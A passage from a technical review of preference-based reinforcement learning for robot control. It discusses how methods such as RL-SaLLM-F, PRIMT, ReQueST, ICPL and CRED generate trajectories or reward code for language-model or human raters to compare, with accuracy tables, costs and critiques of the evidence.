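The instability may come from the generated labels becoming less reliable as the robot improves. Early in training, almost any purposeful path is better than the robot's own. Later, many sampled segments show the gripper already holding the button down, which leaves nothing to improve. If the language model copies such a segment exactly, the label does no harm, because training raises and lowers the predicted reward for the same states by the same amount. If it changes the segment slightly, the program still labels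 the new version as better, which shifts the reward model's predictions in an arbitrary direction. Preference labels on real segments can correct such errors, but this version of the system had none.

Tu and colleagues also scored the generated trajectories with the hidden reward, but only on tasks where that reward depends on states alone, since the trajectories contain no actions. On average, the generated trajectories scored higher than the segments the language model had preferred, and at least as high as those the scripted teacher preferred. Their quality was especially high on the button and drawer tasks, where RL-SaLLM-F beat PEBBLE.

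This is good evidence that the model could usually write something better on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because each label ranks one particular generated segment above one particular sampled segment. The average could be high even if a fair number of labels are wrong, especially if a few trajectories that jump to the goal score very highly.

RL-SaLLM-F needs accurate coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. A simulator provides these directly, but a real robot system has to estimate them. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not handle images directly and suggest using calibrated cameras to recover the positions.

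### Why the same judge became more accurate

Adding generated pairs to the training data also improved the labels on real pairs. The table gives the share of sampled pairs on which the language model agreed with the scripted teacher. Both columns exclude pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the two trajectories.

| Task | Without generated pairs | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 64.8% | 72.3% |
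| Opening a door | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| Unlocking a door | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Pulling a handle | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On offline data, meaning trajectories collected in advance, Tu and colleagues report accuracies of 74.5% and 66.9%.

GPT-4o-mini and its instructions were the same in both columns during online training. Only the reward model trained on the generated trajectories, so GPT-4o-mini learned nothing from them, but the segments it had to judge changed. The generated pairs improved the reward model, which improved the policy, and the better policy produced more varied segments that were easier to tell apart. Tu and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop, because GPT-4o-mini then labels the segments more accurately, which improves the reward model again.

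The paper's other results fit this explanation. On the button task, the judge's accuracy without the order check rose from 58.2% to 63.1% when the system used generated pairs, so the gain does not depend on the check. On the door-unlocking task, the judge's accuracy without the order check was 59.6% when the system trained only on generated pairs and 66.3% when it also trained on the judge's verdicts. The judge was the same in each comparison, but the robots it judged had been trained differently.

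Label accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare raters across different training runs. A mediocre rater whose robot learns quickly will get easy comparisons and can score higher than a good rater whose robot isn't improving. A fair test would give both raters the same pairs of trajectories.

### A larger model and the cost of a run

When Tu and colleagues repeated the drawer-opening task with the larger GPT-4o, it labelled pairs more accurately, wrote better trajectories and produced a better policy. This is only one task, but the result is what one would expect if the method's success depends on how well the model can write trajectories. Because GPT-4o did both the labelling and the writing, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the better policy. A run that used the larger model for only one of them would have shown where the extra ability matters.

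A run with the smaller model cost Tu and colleagues about $2.19, or roughly a tenth of a cent for each of the 2,000 queries. GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much for the same amount of text, so a run with it would cost around $44. They concluded that the smaller model was the better value.

The price rises quickly with longer segments and more questions. When Wang and colleagues ran RL-SaLLM-F for comparison with PRIMT, they used GPT-4o, segments of 100 steps and up to 20,000 labels. They reported an average cost of about $83 on MetaWorld, $55 on ManiSkill and $90 on the DeepMind Control tasks.

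### When the generated trajectory is not better

The language model in RL-SaLLM-F cannot always write a better trajectory. When it fails, the program stores a false label that no later step removes.

These errors may do more harm than ordinary labelling mistakes. When a rater guesses, the errors go in both directions and partly cancel over many pairs. But a language model that gets a task wrong is likely to get it wrong in the same way every time. For example, in a cube-stacking task it might always write a trajectory in which the gripper stops just above the cube and never closes. Labelling this trajectory as the better one is correct when the robot is still waving its arm at random. Once the robot has learned to pick up the cube, the same label trains the reward model to score hovering above grasping.

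Wang and colleagues make this objection and report some evidence for it. RL-SaLLM-F performed poorly early in training on ManiSkill, where the states and actions have many more dimensions than in MetaWorld. They attribute this to how hard it is to write good trajectories directly as low-level numbers, and call the assumption that generated trajectories are always preferable "highly misleading" on such tasks. By the end of training, PRIMT outperformed RL-SaLLM-F by 32% on MetaWorld, 109% on ManiSkill and 19% on the DeepMind Control tasks.

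Readers have good reasons to be careful with these numbers, which come from researchers comparing their own method with a competitor. Wang and colleagues used the released code for RL-SaLLM-F, but replaced its prompts for judging pairs with their own and made the segments ten times longer. They describe the new prompts as an improvement, and GPT-4o is a stronger model than the one Tu and colleagues mostly used, so these changes may have helped. The longer segments probably did not help the generation step, because writing 100 consistent rows of coordinates is much harder than writing ten.

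PRIMT differs from RL-SaLLM-F in several other ways, including how it labels pairs and assigns credit to individual steps. When Wang and colleagues removed PRIMT's early trajectory generation on two tasks, the robot learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level. Both points make it hard to use the final gaps to measure how much damage false labels did.

The gap was more than three times as large on ManiSkill as on MetaWorld, and the prompts and segment length cannot easily explain this because they were the same on both. One reasonable explanation is that trajectories are harder to write for the ManiSkill tasks. Another is that segments are harder to judge on those tasks, in which case verdicts on real segments may also be worse. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scoring the generated ManiSkill trajectories with the hidden reward, as Tu and colleagues did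 on MetaWorld, and counting how often the label was wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report such a count.

An easy precaution would be to have the rater compare each generated pair like any other, and to store the pair only if the new segment wins whichever segment is shown first. This would roughly double the number of comparisons and bring back some of the rater's errors, but these pairs should be easier to judge than most, because a purposeful path differs more from random drifting than two kinds of drifting differ from each other. PRIMT similarly has its raters decide whether a generated trajectory is better.

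### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. No published work appears to test RL-SaLLM-F's generation step with a model newer than GPT-4o, so its failures on ManiSkill may be weak evidence of what a current model could write.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) later asked language models to judge pairs of trajectories in Darkroom, a simple grid world where an agent has to find a goal square. Several open Qwen2.5 models did poorly, mainly because they could not accurately count how often each trajectory visited the goal. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly with the same prompt, and in a sample response it ran a short piece of Python. A grid world is far simpler than a robot arm, but GPT-4o-mini's mistake about which gripper was closer to its button was also an arithmetic mistake, and a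 few lines of code would have caught it. Code could also flag a gripper that moves 0.51 in one step.

In more recent work on the same early-training problem, Wu and colleagues' SPEAR instead uses its rough reward function to guide the robot. The robot produces the better trajectories itself, so they are all physically possible. SPEAR averaged about 88% success on six MetaWorld tasks, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F. The comparison did not include RL-SaLLM-F, so it doesn't show whether writing a reward works better than writing a trajectory. The rough reward was not enough by itself, since policies trained only on rewards written by Text2Reward, the method SPEAR follows to write its own, averaged 46%.

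## Generating trajectories by running programs a model has written

When a language model writes a trajectory as rows of coordinates, the gripper can jump half a unit in one step. PRIMT instead has the model write a program that produces the coordinates. Wang and colleagues call this foresight generation because it happens before the robot starts learning from preferences.

### From a plan to 200 trajectories

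The method has three stages.

1. The language model divides the task into three to five phases. For each phase it gives a subgoal, the kind of movement needed and the physical limits that apply.
2. It translates each phase into Python code, and a main function runs the phases in order.
3. The program runs many times with different starting conditions, such as the position of the robot or the object, and different settings, such as the approach angle, lift height and speed.

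Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 200 trajectories this way and added them to the buffer that supplies the queries. PRIMT's language model and vision-language model then evaluate them like any other trajectories, whereas Tu and colleagues always label the generated trajectory as the better one in its pair.

### The prompt for opening a door

For MetaWorld's door-opening task, the prompt defines each time step as a row of 15 numbers:

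| How many numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 3 | Position of the gripper |
| 1 | How far the gripper is open |
| 3 | Position of the door handle |
| 4 | Orientation of the door handle |
| 3 | Commanded change in the gripper's position |
| 1 | Commanded gripper torque |

The last four numbers are the action. PRIMT's reward model, unlike RL-SaLLM-F's, scores actions as well as states, so the program has to supply both.

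The trajectory must have exactly 100 steps, with no large jumps between steps. It must avoid the table by staying above a height of 0.05, and its actions must match the changes in the gripper's position and opening. The rest of the prompt describes the robot arm, the direction of each axis, the handle's starting and final positions, and when the gripper should open and close.

These constraints rule out the jump in the button example, but they don't guarantee that a door could move as the program describes. The prompt gives two positions for the handle but none for the hinge. A program could satisfy every constraint by moving the handle in a straight line between the two positions, although a real door's handle moves along an arc. The prompt also contains smaller errors. It defines positions as lying between 0 and 1 but puts the handle's goal at −0.2 on one axis, and it gives the handle's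 starting orientation as four zeros, which don't represent a valid rotation.

How much this matters depends on whether a simulator computes the motion. In the prompt's code template, the program builds the list of states and actions itself. The rule that actions must match the state changes also suggests that no simulator is involved, since a simulator would make them match automatically. However, Wang and colleagues show images of generated trajectories in which the gripper tries to press a button and fails, so they may have replayed some of the trajectories in a simulator. It would be safest to run every program's actions in the simulator and store the resulting states and actions, so that a badly planned trajectory is recorded as a failed attempt rather than a physically impossible success.

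### Why a failed attempt can still help

In the images for the button task, some of the generated trajectories succeed, from different starting positions and with the gripper at different heights. Others approach the button and make a plausible attempt to press it but fail. The robot's own early exploration has no clear direction.

Wang and colleagues call the generated trajectories anchors. An anchor gives the rater something clearly different to compare with, and it doesn't have to complete the task. In their conference talk, they contrasted anchors with "optimal demonstrations".

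Suppose a generated trajectory stops the gripper just short of the button, while the robot's own gripper drifts around half a unit away. A rater can easily say that the generated trajectory is better. That label trains the reward model to score positions near the button above positions far from it, so the robot learns to approach. A robot that spends its time near the button is much more likely to press it by accident. When it does, the rater can prefer that success to the generated trajectory, which never reached the button. Both labels are correct, even though the generated trajectory is preferred only in the first comparison.

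This depends on the rater being right, and in PRIMT the rater is not independent of the writer, because GPT-4o both wrote the programs and judged the results. If GPT-4o incorrectly predicts that a door opens with a push, it may generate 200 trajectories that push the door and then rate them above the robot's own. The vision-language model gives some protection because it processes images, which would show that the door hasn't moved.

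### How often an anchor appears in a query

Anchors reduce ambiguity mainly when the program pairs them with the robot's own trajectories. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 trajectories, of which 200 are anchors. If the program draws two at random, the chance of getting one of each is

$$2 \times \frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{800}{999} \approx 32\%$$

Another 4% of pairs contain two anchors. The remaining 64% contain two of the robot's own trajectories, and these are the pairs that are hard to judge early in training. The share of pairs with one of each also falls as the robot gains experience, from 18% when the buffer holds 2,000 trajectories to 4% when it holds 10,000, which the robot would reach after about a million steps.

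PRIMT collects preferences on the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, rather than on random pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that mixed pairs are more likely to be among them. Their claim seems to conflict with Mu and colleagues' argument that selecting pairs by disagreement favours near-ties, and with the results in *CLARIFY*.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Mu and colleagues assume that a reward model's errors on the two segments are unrelated, and this assumption fails when the segments contain almost the same states. Each model then makes almost the same error on both segments, and the errors cancel. Every model predicts about 50%, so the models disagree little. An anchor passes through states that no reward model has learned about yet, so the errors don't cancel and the predictions differ more. Once the models have learned that anchors usually win, they agree,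 and the program chooses other pairs.

Disagreement should therefore favour mixed pairs early in training, when they are most useful. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the chosen pairs were mixed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The selection rule also has limits. According to Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, PEBBLE's code draws the first queries at random. For later queries, it draws a large set of random pairs and keeps those with the most disagreement. Suppose it draws ten pairs for each one it keeps. Mixed pairs could then fill the whole batch if they make up 32% of the random pairs, but at most about 40% of the batch if they make up only 4%.

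### Faster learning, similar final performance

To test foresight generation, Wang and colleagues removed it from PRIMT and trained robots on two tasks, with five random seeds each. One task was opening the door, and the other, from ManiSkill, was picking up a randomly chosen object and moving it to a goal position. Without the generated trajectories, the robots learned more slowly at first but reached a similar success rate by the end. Removing PRIMT's counterfactual edits instead lowered the final success rate considerably.

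The full system also produced fewer undecided labels and more correct ones than the version without foresight generation. Wang and colleagues show the proportions in bar charts but give no percentages in the text. We would expect fewer undecided labels if the anchors make comparisons clearer, but, as with RL-SaLLM-F, some of the improvement may come from the better policy.

Foresight generation may have made learning faster without improving the end result because each run could use up to 20,000 labels, which may be enough for a robot to get through the early stage without help. RL-SaLLM-F could use only 2,000 queries, and its success rates were poor without generated pairs. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that generated trajectories matter more when labels are scarce, as they usually are with human raters.

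The choice of tasks may matter too. The test didn't include pushing a peg into a hole, a task where random movement hardly ever comes close to success and a good example should be especially useful.

The faster learning might also have little to do with comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe putting the generated trajectories in the replay buffer, and PEBBLE trains the policy on everything in that buffer. If PRIMT also trains its policy on the whole buffer, the policy learns directly from 200 examples of purposeful behaviour, which can help even without preferences. In *RLingua* (2024), a language model writes simple, imperfect robot controllers that reduce the amount of practice ordinary reinforcement learning needs.

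A simple experiment could separate the two effects. PEBBLE's code keeps a separate copy of the robot's experience for choosing queries, so adding the 200 trajectories only to that copy would show how much the comparisons contribute without the extra training data.

Impossible motion is a more serious problem if the policy itself trains on the generated trajectories. Tu and colleagues could tolerate it because only their reward model used the generated data. A policy that trains on a trajectory where a door swings open untouched could learn that doors open by themselves.

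### Comparisons far from the robot's own behaviour

Hu and colleagues describe a problem that could apply to any generated trajectory, which they call query-policy misalignment. If a query concerns behaviour that the robot's current policy never produces, the answer does little to help the robot improve, even if it improves the reward model in general. In their illustration, a robot is trying to pick up blocks but gets an answer about not harming people.

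They demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. A scripted teacher gave PEBBLE eight comparisons of five-step segments. When PEBBLE chose the segments at random from all past experience, or by disagreement, the segments typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. The agent learned better when the segments came only from its latest trajectories.

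The same change improved PEBBLE considerably on three simulated walking and running tasks. In another test on such tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer made the results worse.

Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for concentrating on the robot's current behaviour. A Q-function estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the training algorithm adds an error of at most $\alpha$ when it estimates the Q-function. Then the average error in the Q-function, over the same states and actions, is at most

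$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Their experiments use 0.99, so an average reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the error in the Q-function. The formula doesn't include reward errors in places the robot never visits.

This is a good reason to make the reward accurate where the robot already goes. But the formula is for judging the current policy, and the robot also has to find a better one. A robot that has never reached the button still needs to learn that the button is a good place to be.

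A warm start, which fills the buffer with useful trajectories before training, avoids much of Hu and colleagues' objection that searching the whole buffer is wasteful because it finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. The generated trajectories are designed to supply such behaviour. A mixed pair also contains one of the robot's own trajectories, so the answer affects the reward for things the robot actually does. Because the programs start from varied positions, the early parts of their trajectories may also pass through states the robot can already reach.

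The objection gets stronger as the robot improves. Once it can open the door, comparing its behaviour with a failed attempt from before training is easy but nearly useless. The program could stop using anchors at that point, or use a query buffer that discards its oldest trajectories. But Hu and colleagues set the size of such a buffer to 100 for PEBBLE, which is too small to hold 200 anchors.

The evidence for misalignment is also weaker on robot-arm tasks. Hu and colleagues' full method also trains the policy more on recent experience and cuts each answered pair into several shorter ones. On a walking task with 100 queries, it had an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE. On the door-opening task with 3,000 queries, its success rate was 84%, compared with 80% for PEBBLE, but PEBBLE's results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

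Using only recent trajectories can bring back the original problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that if the buffer is very small, the two segments in a pair are likely to be similar, which makes the answer less informative. Pairing the robot's latest trajectories with anchors could make queries both relevant and clear, but neither team tested this.

### Choosing between coordinates and programs

When trajectories are long, having a language model write a program takes much less computation than having it write the coordinates directly. The 200 door-opening trajectories contain 300,000 numbers (200 trajectories of 100 steps, with 15 numbers per step), and a model writing coordinates would have to generate every one. A model writing a program only has to write it once, and running it to produce another 200 trajectories takes almost no extra computation.

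A program's trajectories are also easier to make smooth. A loop that moves the gripper a small distance at each step can't produce a sudden jump. This advantage is clearest for robot arms, where a program can move the gripper from point to point, whereas a program for a walking robot has to deal with balance and contact with the ground at every step. Wang and colleagues ran PRIMT on two such tasks but didn't test what foresight generation contributed to the results on them.

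The main disadvantage is that someone has to describe the axes, the gripper's controls, the important positions and the physical limits in the prompt for each new environment. Anyone who can do that has much of what they need to write a rough reward function, or to have a language model write one, as SPEAR does. RL-SaLLM-F needs accurate coordinates too, but its model doesn't have to work out how to control the robot.

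The 200 trajectories may also be less varied than they seem. They differ in starting positions and settings, but runs of the same program share a plan, so a mistake in the plan affects every run. Asking the language model for several programs with different plans would reduce this risk with little extra work. RL-SaLLM-F instead generates a new trajectory for each query, starting from one of the robot's own, so its examples can change as the robot improves.

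For a short movement towards a known position, writing coordinates is simpler and may be good enough. Programs seem better for longer tasks with several phases, provided a simulator runs them and records what happens. A direct test would replace PRIMT's programs with coordinates written by the same model and leave the rest of PRIMT unchanged.

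## Generating behaviour for people to compare

Neither RL-SaLLM-F nor PRIMT shows its generated trajectories to people. Other researchers have generated behaviour for human raters since at least 2017, at first without language models. Their studies are small, and most measured how well the robot learned, not how easy the raters found the questions.

### Searching for the most useful pair

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program create both trajectories in each query from scratch. They worked on autonomous driving and assumed that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. The program tracks which weights are still plausible and searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison would rule out the most weights, whichever one the person prefers. The search covers only motions that obey the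 car's dynamics, so the car could drive every trajectory in a query. In simulation, the learned reward converged faster than with methods that did not select queries or did not generate trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method with people.

The search uses volume removal, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues later proved gives its highest score to two identical trajectories. This flaw is more serious when a program generates its own trajectories, because it can generate the same one twice, while a stored collection rarely contains duplicates. The search is also slow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) calls it impractical to run the search for every query while a person waits, and proposes choosing queries in batches.

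Two options can also be too different to compare, according to Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. They model a user as having an ideal option, and assume that people judge an option less precisely the further it is from that ideal. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances of two options from the ideal, the probability that the user chooses $A$ is

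$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ sets how noisy the user's judgement is. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is one third and all the options lie on a line, with the ideal 1 unit from the midpoint of the pair. If the options are 1 unit either side of the midpoint, the user picks the better one 95% of the time. If they are 0.1 units either side, this falls to 70%, and it is also 70% if they are 10 units either side. The program therefore creates pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

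This is an assumption about people, not a measurement, but it suggests a limit on how useful the anchors in PRIMT can be. The anchors help because they differ clearly from the robot's own trajectories. A large difference should be harmless when it relates to the task's goal, such as whether the gripper gets near the button. If the trajectories also differ in speed, route and posture, the choice could become harder because the rater has more criteria to weigh.

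### Hypothetical behaviour from a learned simulator

The search for driving trajectories needs a known model of how the car moves. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that instead trains a neural network on recorded experience to model how the environment behaves. A program uses the network to create trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

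The program looks for four kinds of trajectory: those that several reward models score differently, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The high-reward ones are especially useful for finding mistakes, because if the reward model scores bad behaviour highly, the user sees it and can correct the score before the robot acts on it.

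A program that may invent any trajectory can invent nonsense, so ReQueST balances usefulness against realism:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ is how useful a label for trajectory $\tau$ would be, $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With $\lambda = 0$, the program can produce trajectories that break the rules of the environment, as the language model in RL-SaLLM-F does.

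The best balance depended on the task. Reddy and colleagues designed a navigation task in which the agent almost never reached a trap during training and needed unrealistic trajectories to learn about it. In a car-racing game, the results were best when every trajectory was possible under the learned model. A program stood in for the user in both tasks, so neither result shows how unrealistic a clip can be before it stops making sense to a person.

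Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with people. Their agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena. A network learned from their recordings to predict the next video frames after each action, and then produced clips of behaviour that had never happened.

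One contractor watched clips of 50 frames, less than a second of play, and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, rather than comparing pairs of clips. After 500 of these sketches, the program used the first reward model to create 200 more clips with very high or very low predicted reward, and a contractor sketched those too. Rahtz and colleagues put the time per sketch at about 90 seconds, but all 700 sketches took ten hours, which works out at 51 seconds each. A sketch takes longer than the three to five seconds Christiano's contractors needed per comparison, but it gives dozens of reward values instead of one verdict.

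The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. With ReQueST, the only falls during training happened while the contractors were exploring, and there were 3 to 20 times fewer of them.

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the simpler labels from the original method. With these labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

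The study shows that people can give useful feedback on behaviour generated by a neural network, at least when the video is good enough to follow. It is weak evidence about people in general because so few people drew sketches, and it doesn't test whether generated clips are easier to compare.

### How ICPL uses a person's choices

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as code, rather than trajectories, and a person judges the behaviour that each function produces. The method is called In-Context Preference Learning because the model learns about the person's preferences only from its prompt.

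1. The language model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions that run without errors.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each function.
3. The person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst.
4. The program puts the two corresponding reward functions into the next prompt. It adds a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and a description of how the best function differs from earlier winners.
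5. The language model writes six new functions, and the cycle repeats.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Yu and colleagues count the whole process as 49 queries, because each round takes nine comparisons (five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five) and the final choice takes four. The person makes only 11 decisions but has to watch 30 videos.

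ICPL produces reward code. It has no reward network or Bradley-Terry formula, and a person's choice affects the reward only through the next prompt. One advantage is that a designer can read the code. In one run with a scripted rater, the best function for a running humanoid gave speed half of the weight in the first round and 80% in the fourth. In the fifth round, the language model added a term for staying upright. The humanoid's score rose from 5.8 to 8.2 over the five rounds.

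This also means ICPL's results are only indirect evidence about fitted reward models. The same videos could be used to train one, since each round ranks the best policy above the other five and the remaining four above the worst. Doing so would show whether choices between such different behaviours are good training data, but ICPL doesn't include this step.

### ICPL with a scripted rater

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL on nine simulated tasks, using GPT-4 as the language model and a scripted rater that picked the best and worst policies by their true task score. The table gives the best score from five runs on four of the harder tasks. The "no feedback" column shows results when GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without receiving any preferences.

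| Task | PEBBLE, 49 queries | PEBBLE, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, 49 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Shadow hand turning an object | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro hand turning an object | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

ICPL did far better than PEBBLE with a tiny fraction of the queries, but the comparison favours ICPL. Its language model starts with a task description and code, which PEBBLE doesn't get. An ICPL run also trains 30 policies and keeps the best one's score. ICPL without feedback has the same advantages, and it also beat PEBBLE on all four tasks. On every task except the ant, it achieved most of full ICPL's lead over PEBBLE given 15,000 queries.

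The gap between the last two columns is therefore the fair measure of what preferences add, and it is substantial for the ant and the Shadow hand but small for the Allegro hand.

It is less clear that picking the worst video helps. Yu and colleagues tested a version whose prompts left out the bad examples, the training records and the descriptions of differences. That version scored higher than full ICPL on three of the nine tasks and lower on four. Finding the worst video takes 20 of the 49 queries, so dropping it could save a person considerable effort.

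### ICPL with people

Seven volunteers who had not seen the tasks before then replaced the scripted rater, five on the existing tasks and two on a new one. Yu and colleagues left out three tasks that the language model could solve without feedback. They also left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people could not tell from the video whether it was obeying.

| Task | No feedback | Scripted rater | Volunteers |
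|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (closer to zero is better) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant running | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The volunteers' scores are higher than the no-feedback scores on all five tasks, though Yu and colleagues claim an improvement on only three. Their caution is reasonable, because every gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the no-feedback runs. Part of any gain may also come from using a newer model, since the volunteers' runs used GPT-4o while the no-feedback scores come from the earlier experiments with GPT-4.

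The evidence that the volunteers helped is strongest on the ant task. Their runs there varied so little (a standard deviation of 0.37) that even the average run must have scored above 10, which is better than the best run without feedback. The scoring was also stricter for the volunteers, because their result was the score of the video they finally chose, while the scripted rater's result was always the score of the best policy.

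Yu and colleagues describe a mistake one volunteer made in the first round of the humanoid task. The six policies had true scores of 0.2, 0.6, 2.5, 2.7, 4.5 and 5.9. The volunteer rejected the two worst, which mostly spun on the spot, and saw that the next two were slow. But the last two humanoids ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer wrongly judged the one scoring 4.5 to be faster than the one scoring 5.9. People in the S-EPOA experiment also made more mistakes when the gap was small. The volunteer's mistake did little harm, because the chosen function was still a good one for the language model to build on, and the volunteer's choice in the next round scored 6.1.

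The new task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", which has no obvious score. With most reward functions, the humanoid raised one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer preferred a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A scripted rater that measured height off the ground would have chosen the one-legged jump. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

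Twenty other people compared the final jump with the best one produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the final jump. This is good evidence that it looked better, but all 20 compared the same two videos, so the comparison doesn't show how often another volunteer would get a similar result.

ICPL's main practical problem is that a volunteer waits several hours for the policies to train before seeing the next six videos, and each experiment took two or three days. Yu and colleagues mention related work by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in which a language model proposes settings for a four-legged robot's movement and people rank the resulting trajectories.

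### Correcting a single trajectory in words

A rater who can't choose between two bad trajectories may still know what is wrong with one of them. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) show the rater one trajectory and ask for a correction such as "move farther from the stove".

To use the correction, a program has to connect the words with movement. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a language model called T5 turns the phrase into a list of the same length, $\psi$. Training minimises

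$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

which makes the phrase point in the same direction as the change from trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$. On new examples, the directions agreed 85% of the time in one simulator and 83% in another. The phrases describe differences and not preferences, so different users can share the same networks.

A correction can then improve the robot's behaviour directly. The program searches a stored set of trajectories for the one whose difference from the current trajectory best matches the phrase. It does not create new motion. In simulation, this method improved the trajectories, but it sometimes kept switching between a few good ones because each step uses only the latest correction.

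The program can also learn a reward from the correction. It adds the phrase to the trajectory, which gives $\phi + \psi$, and treats the result as an imagined trajectory that the person would prefer to the one on screen. It also assumes that people mention the change that matters most, so it treats this imagined trajectory as better than those that other phrases would have produced.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\phi$, with weights $w$. A person who says "move farther from the pan" when "move faster" was also possible gives the program two facts:

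$$w \cdot \psi_{\text{pan}} > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot \psi_{\text{pan}} > w \cdot \psi_{\text{faster}}$$

Distance from the pan matters more than speed. If two trajectories differed in both distance and speed, an ordinary comparison would not show which difference decided the choice.

As in RL-SaLLM-F, the program labels an unseen trajectory as the winner without asking anyone to judge it. The label is more trustworthy here because the person asked for the change. But the imagined trajectory may not match any real one. Training keeps the length of $\phi$ at 1 or less and the length of $\psi$ close to 1, so a request such as "a little farther from the pan" can move the imagined trajectory beyond anything the robot could do.

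### Ten people and a real robot arm

Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. In one part of the study, participants typed up to ten corrections until they were satisfied with the trajectory. In the other, they taught the robot their preferences twice, once with 20 corrections and once with 20 ordinary comparisons. Half started with the corrections and half with the comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

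Participants rated the language method 23.9% higher on average than comparisons in a survey that covered, among other things, how quickly the robot adapted. Each correction, including the typing, took 11.3% less time than a comparison. Nine participants found the language method time-efficient, and only one said this of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

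The time saving is modest, given that a correction requires watching one trajectory and a comparison requires watching two. The comparisons also used random pairs of trajectories, and well-chosen pairs might have done better. The method handles only the kinds of change in its training data, so someone would have to collect new examples before a person could tell the robot to avoid an object not in that data.

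### Changing the scene to make the difference visible

CRED generates pairs of trajectories for people to compare without using a language model to write them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced the method and tested it with ten simulated users. GPT-4 wrote some of the grid maps for that study. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it with 25 people, without a foundation model.

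Like Sadigh and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and track which weights are plausible. The program samples several widely differing sets of weights and, for each set, computes the best trajectory for a person with those preferences. It then uses the formula from Bıyık and colleagues to pick the pair of trajectories that would give the most information.

The other part of CRED changes the environment. Suppose a delivery robot needs to learn whether its user minds it driving on asphalt. If every route to the customer is asphalt, comparing routes cannot reveal this. The program can create a version of the same streets with one route covered in grass, so that the user's choice between the two routes reveals the preference. A search algorithm tries different surfaces, or different positions for objects on a table, and keeps the scene that gives the most informative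 pair of trajectories.

This avoids one common cause of ambiguity, since both trajectories are good by somebody's standards rather than aimless. However, the designer has to know the relevant features in advance and have a planner that can compute good trajectories.

In the human study, participants saw the two trajectories as arrows drawn on a picture of the scene. They answered six queries about carrying coffee across a cluttered table and six about delivering food through a street network. Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two other sources of pairs: random trajectories in randomly changed scenes, and trajectories from a policy trained on the current best estimate of the reward, with some random actions mixed in. The table gives medians.

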